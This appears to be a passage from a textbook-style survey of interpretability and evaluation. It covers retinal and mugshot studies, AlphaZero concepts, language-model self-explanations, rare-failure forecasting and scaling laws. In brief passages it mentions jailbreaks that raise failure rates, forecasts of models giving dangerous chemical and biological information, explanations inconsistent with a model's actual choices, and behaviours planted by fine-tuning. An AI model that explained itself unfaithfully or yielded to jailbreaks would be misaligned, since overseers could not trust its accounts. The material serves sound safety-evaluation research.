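Documentation is evidence about how the developers worked, and only indirectly about whether the pattern will hold next year. A team can train a model on a spurious pattern despite being careful, or find a real one by luck. Documentation also can't explain why the pattern exists. Selbst and Barocas concede that intuition and documentation will both fail for some models. They also point out that a lender could use an accurate, well-documented prediction of default to find people in underserved communities and charge them more than their risk justifies. In that case the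 pattern would be real, and the objection would be to the lending policy.

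## Putting a machine-found pattern into words people can use

Nobody has explained what in a chest X-ray reveals a patient's race. Neural networks can also tell a man's retina from a woman's in photographs, which eye doctors can't do. But for the retina, researchers have put part of the pattern into words and taught it to people.

### From a network to five differences

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues worked in four phases. In the first, they took a network that could already classify everyday pictures and fine-tuned it to tell sex from retinal photographs. The photographs came from a public collection and a Vancouver hospital, and the researchers left out diseased eyes so that the network couldn't rely on illnesses more common in one sex. On new photographs, its AUROC was 0.728 for the hospital's images and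 0.658 for the public ones. A second network, trained on shuffled labels, did no better than guessing.

In the second phase, heat maps mostly highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Another tool altered photographs to raise the network's confidence that an eye was male or female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like vessels, and their discs had sharper edges. From these pictures, the researchers formed 14 hypotheses about differences they could measure, such as more branching vessels in men.

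They were wise to treat the pictures only as inspiration, because their heat maps were partly based on guided backpropagation, a method whose maps hardly change when random numbers replace a network's weights.

In the third phase they measured all 14 differences in 100 new photographs, and in the fourth they remeasured the nine most promising in another 400. A tenth, vessel coverage near the centre of vision, also met the usual 5% threshold in the third phase, but they didn't retest it. Each effect size in the table is the gap between the male and female averages divided by the typical spread within each sex.

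| Hypothesis about male eyes | Effect size in 100 photographs | Effect size in 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
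| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| More vessel coverage overall | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Smaller vessel-free zone at the centre of vision | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| More vessel coverage in the lower quarter nearest the temple | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |

All nine effects shrank, as usually happens when researchers pick the best results from a small sample, because those results tend to be exaggerated by chance. The evidence for the optic disc claim looked overwhelming in the first 100 photographs, and the claim would have made a believable finding.

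Of the surviving five, vessel length and coverage of the upper quarter are the least secure, because they only just passed the final test. The 500 photographs came from 367 patients, so some people contributed both eyes. The standard test treats every photograph as independent and will therefore slightly overstate the certainty of the results.

### Teaching people the differences

The researchers then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person looked at 100 pairs of one male and one female eye and tried to pick the male one. The ophthalmologists got 51.6% right and the others 52.0%, neither distinguishable from chance.

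Everyone then had a lesson of about 15 minutes. A short presentation described and illustrated the differences, and then participants practiced on 50 pairs, seeing the correct answer after each. On another 100 pairs without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9%, no better than the non-experts, who scored 66.2%. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an older study of sexing day-old chicks, in which novices matched professionals after being told which feature to look for.

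### How much the lesson captured

A simple measure of how much of a network's ability people have acquired is

$$\text{share captured} = \frac{\text{taught people's accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{network's accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

Both accuracies have to come from the same task. People chose the male eye from a pair, which is the task that AUROC scores, so AUROC is the right figure to use. For the ophthalmologists and the hospital's images, this gives

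$$\frac{0.659 - 0.5}{0.728 - 0.5} \approx 0.70.$$

A network with this AUROC would typically classify about 67% of single photographs correctly. Using that figure in the formula by mistake would give a share of about 0.96.

The result is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the network's AUROC runs from 0.667 to 0.789, so the share could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95. Using the public images' AUROC of 0.658 gives a share of about 1. Delavari and colleagues say that people performed on a par with the network, consistent with their having learned everything there was to learn from it. That is possible, but the hospital figure suggests that they did not learn all of it.

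The share falls to 0.34 when measured against a better network, which Poplin and colleagues trained on about 1.8 million images in 2018 and which reached an AUROC of 0.97. This comparison is loose because the photographs differ, and part of a large network's advantage may not carry over to photographs from other sources. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained on a large British collection. Its accuracy on single photographs fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data, according to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*.

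In Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), Ipek Oruç, who led the retinal study, takes the gap between 66% and 100% as a sign of differences that nobody has discovered yet. Such differences probably explain part of the gap, but people may also fail to judge the known differences by eye. Male eyes averaged 349 branching points and female eyes 333, with a spread of about 55 within each sex, and nobody can count them at a glance. The network may also combine many cues more consistently than a person can, and some of its cues may be too faint for people to see.

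The numerator has a problem too. Someone who counted branching points perfectly, and used nothing else, would choose correctly in about 58% of pairs. Perfect measurement of all five confirmed differences would give about 65% if they were unrelated to one another. Four of the five describe the same network of vessels, so the true figure is probably lower, unless some of the measurements happen to cancel noise in others. Yet people scored 66%. The practice pairs may have taught them something that the descriptions left out, or the differences may have been larger in the test photographs than in the 400. A group that practised without hearing the descriptions would have helped to settle this, but everyone received both the practice and the descriptions.

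The third and fourth phases also tested the photographs rather than the network, so they show that men's and women's eyes differ in these five ways, but not that the network uses any of them. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in 2026, still describes the features behind such predictions as elusive. Oruç's group has meanwhile moved on to a more medically useful question. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) ask whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women, using 2,967 images matched for age, ethnicity, severity and other factors.

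### Naming the difference between two faces

The retinal researchers wrote their own hypotheses after looking at the pictures, so another team might have written different ones. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, call this the Rorschach problem, after the inkblot test. When researchers have an idea while looking at strange images, nobody can tell whether it came from the images or from the researchers. To address this, Ludwig and Mullainathan had strangers name the patterns.

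They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or offend again. A model that combined the defendant's record, charge, age and sex with the police photograph predicted these decisions with an AUROC of 0.780. A network that had only the photograph reached 0.625. By a formula of the same form as the share captured, the face accounts for

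$$\frac{0.625 - 0.5}{0.780 - 0.5} \approx 45\%$$

of what is predictable. When Ludwig and Mullainathan measured accuracy by the proportion of variance explained, the figure was only 27%, so any share of this kind depends a good deal on the measure chosen.

The network predicts what judges do, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim that a face reveals who will commit a crime. They think the judges are probably making a mistake, since the face seemed too weakly related to rearrest to justify the weight the judges gave it. This conclusion is tentative, because rearrest records exist only for people the judges released and depend on whom the police choose to arrest.

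Most of the pattern was new. Together, age, sex, race, skin tone, ratings of qualities such as trustworthiness, and people's own guesses about whom a judge would jail explained only 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. Those guesses were right for 51.4% of pairs, barely better than chance.

Heat maps could not describe the pattern in words. When the researchers tried one on a network that estimates age, it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a more selective map would have shown only where to look, without identifying what to look for.

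They therefore made pairs of artificial faces that differed mainly in the network's predicted likelihood of detention. Adjusting the pixels directly to raise the prediction gives an image that no longer looks like a face, so they trained a second system to generate realistic police photographs and searched only among the faces it could produce.

Participants saw these pairs and guessed which face the network rated as more likely to be jailed. They were paid for correct answers and got feedback after each guess. Their accuracy rose from slightly above chance to nearly 70%. The network's own ratings define the correct answers, so its accuracy is 100% and the share captured is nearly 0.4. Participants reached this level before anyone had put the pattern into words.

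Participants then described the difference in their own words, and over 30% named some version of "well-groomed", according to Bocconi University. A separate group rated real photographs for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions. The researchers then made new pairs in which grooming stayed the same, and participants consistently named a second feature, "heavy-faced".

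Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the quarters with the heaviest and least heavy faces. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences was smaller, at 4.8 points. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either feature.

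Unlike the retinal study, this study checked the words against both the network and the judges. It also guarded better against chance results. The researchers set aside 19,009 cases and didn't touch them until the journal had accepted the article, and the main results held in those cases too.

It remains uncertain whether grooming itself influences judges. In a laboratory experiment, participants acting as judges jailed defendants more often when researchers had altered the defendants' photographs to look less groomed or less heavy-faced. This suggests an effect, but the participants weren't judges. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue more generally that people can learn from AI systems by combining explanation tools with causal reasoning. Causal reasoning is needed here because naming a pattern well doesn't establish whether changing a defendant's grooming would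 change a judge's decision.

The procedure can find only features that the image generator can draw and participants have words for. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that it can't produce a wholly new concept, as gravity was when it was discovered.

### Teaching chess by example

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn a concept that has no name. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas inside AlphaZero that human players lack.

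The researchers represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's hidden state, and searched for directions that separate the line of play it selects from lines it evaluates and rejects. Such a search can return many directions, most of them useless to a person, so they kept only concepts that were teachable, meaning that another network could learn them from example positions, and new, meaning that they contained information missing from human games.

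Four grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

The grandmasters' average score rose from 24% before the lesson to 46.5% after it. Their score before the lesson is a better baseline than chance because grandmasters are already skilled, and AlphaZero's own score is 100% by definition. The lesson therefore closed $(46.5-24)/(100-24)$, or about 30%, of the gap between the grandmasters and AlphaZero.

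All four players improved, but this is weak evidence about how much they learned. The percentages are consistent with only about a dozen puzzles per stage, so one more correct move could add about eight percentage points. There was also no comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from the players getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play, which they might have learned from any set of its solutions.

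The lesson consisted of positions and moves, with no verbal description of the concepts. Teaching this way doesn't require existing words for the concepts, but it makes the result harder to check. A reader can measure whether male eyes have more branching vessels, but a grandmaster who has learned an idea from examples may not be able to say what it is, and two grandmasters may have learned different ideas.

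*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect such concepts. In a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level, the researchers could read familiar ideas such as control of the centre from the early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from the deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may use ideas that players have no names for, or they may just store the familiar ones in a form that is harder to read.

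### Descriptions written by language models

Naming features with human participants is slow, and a feature dictionary can contain thousands of entries, so researchers have started to give the job to language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Rajiv Movva and colleagues start with a collection of texts and an outcome, such as headlines and how often people clicked on them. They train a sparse autoencoder on numerical summaries of the texts, pick the features that best predict the outcome, and have a language model describe each one in a phrase such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". Each phrase is a hypothesis about why people click. On real data, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods they compared it with.

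Their later paper, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), applies the idea to people's choices between chatbot answers. A small number of features described in words accounted for more than half of what a black-box model could predict about those choices. Reddit users, for instance, preferred informal answers and jokes, while the people who labelled some other data sets disliked them.

This use of dictionaries differs from steering or monitoring a model, where their record is mixed. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for using dictionaries to find concepts nobody had thought to look for. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also treats them as a source of hypotheses for social science, and says the hypotheses must be tested on the same large scale as they are generated. Language models have also written hypotheses without a dictionary,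 as in Ravuru and Srivastava's 2026 search for shortcuts in text classifiers.

### Catching a plausible but wrong description

A language model will nearly always produce a fluent description, whether or not the description is right. Suppose a feature is active on headlines that address the reader as "you", and the twenty strongest examples happen to be mostly about health. A language model that sees only those twenty may well describe the feature as "about health".

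Testing the description on new headlines reveals the mistake. A second model, or a person, reads the description without seeing the feature's activity and marks which of 1,000 new headlines fit it. Suppose 200 of them are about health, and the feature is active on 24 of these (12%) and on 76 of the other 800 (9.5%). Knowing that a headline is about health then barely helps predict whether the feature is active. The description "addresses the reader" would have picked out nearly all 100 active headlines.

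If the comparison headlines in this test are random, a description that is much too broad can pass, just as "sport" would for the neuron that fires on tennis serves. The test is harder with near misses, which here would be headlines about health that never say "you".

A description can also match its feature perfectly and still be wrong about the world, because the feature was linked with the outcome only by coincidence. Delavari and colleagues tested 14 hypotheses, but someone who tests 1,000 features at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 50 to pass even if none has a real connection with clicks, and two or three of those to pass again on a second sample. Testing on new data is therefore not enough, and the threshold must also get stricter as the number of hypotheses grows. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% for 1,000 features.

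If the claim is about what a model uses, the analyst can then edit the described property in a text and check whether the model's output changes, as in the tests for spurious cues. These checks help little if the model that judges the descriptions tends to interpret words the same way as the model that wrote them. Both might apply "surprising" so loosely that it fits almost any headline, and the scores would still be high. The analyst can detect this by having people label a sample of the same texts.

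## Predicting what a finished model will output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the expectation that people who can see a model's formula can work out its predictions. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

### People with the formula in front of them

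All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and the same prediction from the model. Only the presentation of the model differed. In the first two experiments, some participants had a model that used two of the facts and others had one that used all eight, and only some in each group could see the formula. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Participants guessed the model's prediction for a new apartment before seeing it.

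People who could see the two-fact formula predicted its output best. Those who could see the eight-fact formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. Publishing a formula evidently helps people predict its output only if the formula is short enough to use.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing a mistake. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's price was far too high, because the second and third bathrooms alone added $700,000. When participants then gave their own estimates, those who had seen the formula stayed closer to the model's price. This happened in three of the four experiments. In the exception, participants had written down their own price before they knew there was a model. In the last experiment, a message pointing out the odd mix of rooms made the difference disappear, which fits the researchers'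 explanation that the formula had distracted people from the apartment.

People who couldn't see the formula seem to have assumed that the model would account for the strange layout. That assumption was wrong, but their own prices were better. Predicting a model's output and noticing that the output is wrong are therefore separate skills, and training people to predict outputs may not make them better at noticing errors.

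The participants were not property experts, and few models are as simple as these. Chatbot users cannot calculate a chatbot's answers from a formula. Most people see a few answers and guess how well it will answer other questions.

### Generalising from one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of people guessing whether a language model would answer a question correctly. Each participant estimated the chance of a correct answer, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in standard tests, covering subjects from law to arithmetic.

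For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, but the revisions they did make followed a pattern. BERT, a small language model, was trained on the survey and predicted whether people would change their minds with an AUROC of 0.81. It predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In some examples, seeing the model fail an easy question made people doubt that it could answer a hard one, while seeing it pass made little difference.

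Language models can fail in places where a student wouldn't. For example, Meta's Llama-2 70B worked out which position one footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical question about a teammate.

A stronger model can be worse in use when people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not easier single-variable calculus. The second does at least as well on any fixed exam. But someone who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all three subjects, and if they ask about each equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong. Someone who correctly concludes that the first model can do only arithmetic will ask it nothing else and get no wrong answers.

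To look for this effect in eight real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's results. If $b$ is a person's belief that an answer will be right, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for one question is

$$y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

which they then averaged and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A larger $\alpha$ represents a more cautious user. With $\alpha = 1$, the user relies on the model when at least 50% sure that it is right, and GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With $\alpha = 99$, the user has to be 99% sure, and GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379. The best score was then 0.392, for Alpaca, a far weaker model.

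The reversal rests on small differences in score. When $\alpha$ is 99, the score is almost entirely the average doubt, $1-b$, about questions that the model gets wrong. All eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, so people would have been roughly 60% confident in any model's wrong answers. A gap of about one percentage point, estimated from 500 pairs of questions, is weak evidence that GPT-4 was the most misleading. The beliefs also came from BERT's imitation of the survey responses. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's greater ability did not help people tell where it would fail. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones fail on different questions, so the scores are out of date.

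### Asking the model for its reasons

Readers can also use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict its other answers. If the explanation is that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals do, a reader will expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), which gives this example, notes that for longer texts, an explanation can only narrow down the possible outputs. A reader may learn from it that a news summary will mention the main event, but not how the summary will be worded.

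Researchers test explanations by having someone predict the model's answer to a related question, with and without the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran this test with 28 volunteers and GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct predictions on 700 questions, which could be luck. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people, but the effect on confidence is much clearer. One volunteer's comments show how an explanation can mislead. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, so the volunteer wrongly predicted that it would call police work dangerous.

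Other language models benefit more from explanations. In the same study, two language models predicted the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3. Explanations raised the weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) reports a larger test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A typical question described a patient and asked whether the patient had heart disease, and a second version changed one or two of the facts. Five other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second version. Explanations delivered 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in these predictions, calculated in the same way as for the chess grandmasters.

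Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to get the second answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated principle was to avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

A model's own explanations were also more useful than other models' explanations of the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information about how the model decides that the others lack. But the advantage was small. It was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, where a model's own explanations delivered 35.9% of the possible improvement and other models' explanations delivered 31.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any plausible reason for the answer.

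*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When an automated investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30. The researchers collected many such edits and asked a second language model to predict which ones would change the behaviour.

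Tools that read the first model's hidden states, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve these predictions, although the same kinds of tool had helped find behaviour that researchers had planted by fine-tuning. Planted behaviour often shows up as a concept foreign to the conversation. Here, the cause was already in the prompt, and the predictor had to work out its effect. One tool described hidden states in ordinary language, but its descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

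Models did better after training on the results of such edits, predicting changes in their own answers about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the conversation. However, a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of inside knowledge. *Introspective Coupling* (2026), by contrast, reports that its own training method enabled a model to explain its current behaviour better than an outside model did. Whether models have inside knowledge of themselves is still an open question, but nothing so far suggests that developers can rely on a model's account of itself where a mistake would have serious consequences.

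Anyone with access to the model can also run the edited prompt and see what it outputs. This is more reliable than any explanation, provided the behaviour is common enough to appear in a test.

### What clean tests rule out

Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate $p$ and a developer runs $n$ independent tests. The chance that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

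$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$ (the *rule of three*). With 10,000 such tests, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, but these tests can't establish that.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports 8 failures in 100,000 runs of a fine-tuned model. At that rate, a developer who stopped after 10,000 runs would have had a 45% chance of seeing no failures. Engineers sometimes ask for "five nines", or 99.999% reliability. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 tests with no failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives an upper bound of 5.3 failures per million for mathematics models that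 made no errors on a type of problem, which would still allow 5,300 failures in a billion uses.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the way people will use the model. Rewording 100 questions 100 times each gives 10,000 tests, but they are much weaker evidence of how the model will handle new questions than 10,000 separate questions would be. In the mathematics models that failed, errors were concentrated on problems where some of the numbers took a few particular values, so a test set without those values would have made the models look more reliable than they were.

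Use can also differ from testing because some users try to cause failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, can make catastrophic failures much more common. Even if a model passes every test on ordinary prompts, those tests don't put a bound on how often it will fail when users try to jailbreak it.

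*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates how many incidents a developer should expect by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. It repeats the calculation under different definitions of failure, because the definition affects the measured rate and the estimate changes in proportion to that rate.

### Extrapolating from the worst test prompts

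Counting passes and failures discards useful information. Two prompts may both get a refusal when tested once, even though one would produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts and the other almost never. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

They first measure, for each test prompt, the probability $p$ that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, they can calculate $p$ from the probabilities that the model gives to each token. Otherwise they sample many responses and count. They then convert each probability to a score,

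$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and keep the ten highest. Among 1,000 test prompts, the highest score represents roughly the worst prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest represents the worst in 100. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, the next step is to fit a straight line through the ten points:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b.$$

To forecast the worst of $n$ future prompts, they set $S$ to $1/n$. This gives a score of $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$, which they convert back to a probability.

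The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three types as the number of quantities grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, which gives a straight line at high scores.

A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of $p$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and it continues to shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase.

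| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, and the rule of three would give only an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the average failure rate. According to the forecast, a million prompts will probably include one that produces the failure about once in 15 attempts.

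A failure can also become likely across many prompts when no single prompt is likely to cause one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, by drawing probabilities from the measured prompts and the extended line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The paper's summary reports a higher figure, 86%, for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

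On average, forecasts of the worst prompt were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method was still better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also underestimated the probability only 34% of the time, against 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are the worse kind of error for safety because they make a model look safer than it is.

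In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word that a useful answer would contain. They excluded substances for which any of the first 100 prompts already succeeded more than half the time, since a developer would not need a forecast for those. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

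All these tests extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 or less, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would mean running them all. The test prompts and the later ones also came from the same generator. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, as attackers do when they learn what works.

### When the worst prompts are of a different kind

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

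The method can fail if the line bends upwards beyond the test data, or if the test set lacks a rare and especially dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in 10,000 is of this kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 uses will include about ten. A line fitted to a test set without any describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it better won't help if those prompts contain no information about the rare ones.

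A second, opposite error tends to make the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but on a logarithmic scale such a score is on average rarer than that. This may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. A developer can't count on the two errors cancelling, because the first depends on the model and the prompts.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. A developer could estimate from the data which of the three types of distribution to use, but *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) cautions that such estimates are unreliable. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports successful forecasts of the worst risk among unseen questions. However, its data were 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, and it used 30% of them to forecast the other 70%, a much shorter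 extrapolation than a developer would need.

Other researchers avoid extrapolation by making rare failures easier to observe. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause partway through the model's responses and shift more of the sampling budget to those that seem most likely to end in failure, judging by the model's hidden states. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with plain sampling. Schwarzer and Niekum object to methods that deliberately produce many failures, because severe ones may be dangerous even in a test. This objection is stronger for a system that can act in the world than for one that only writes text.

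They propose changing the model so that its behavior is easier to forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, and train the model so that the forecast from the test set matches the results on the deployment set. They block changes that would raise a prompt's risk score, because the model could otherwise become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error by a median factor of 3.3. The large set presumably has to include some of the rare, dangerous prompts, so the training may do little for an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

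## Forecasting a model's test scores before training it

To predict how a planned model will score, a developer has to train much smaller models and extend the trend in their results. This works well for a language model's average error on text but is less reliable for scores on particular tasks.

### The formula

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A *scaling law* is a formula that links the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised this version:

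$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and training text, because the next word can't be predicted with certainty. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

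Suppose that both exponents are 0.3, that $E$ is 1.7, and that a small model has two penalties of 0.4 each, for a loss of 2.5. Using ten times as many weights roughly halves one penalty, and using ten times as much text roughly halves the other, because $10^{0.3}$ is about 2. Doing both lowers the loss to about 2.1, and doing both again lowers it to about 1.9, but the loss never falls below 1.7.

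Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so each step costs 100 times as much as the one before. For a fixed amount of computation $C$, the loss is lowest where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. Both penalties then shrink together as $C$ grows, and

$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Hoffmann and colleagues used over 400 models to find the five constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that the models had 70 million to over 16 billion weights and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A program searched for the constants that brought the formula's predictions closest to the measured losses, using a measure of error that limits the influence of unusual runs. It repeated the search from many starting points because a single search can settle on poor values.

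The fit implied that the number of weights and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. An influential 2020 law by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had implied that the number of weights should grow much faster than the text, and developers built models accordingly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 had only one or two training tokens per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 20.

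### Extending the curve

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company fitted the simpler formula $L(C) = aC^b + c$ to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, it forecast the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The forecast was highly accurate. OpenAI made a more limited claim about abilities, saying it could predict "some aspects" of performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

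OpenAI published its forecast only afterwards, but Delphi's developers registered theirs for this family of open models in advance. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the developers predicted the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion weights, to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the computation needed to train it.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Hoffmann and colleagues' formula on their own data. The formula fitted the full set of runs well, but when it was fitted only to the runs that used less computation, its predictions for the larger runs got worse as the gap in computation widened. A close fit to past runs is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be right.

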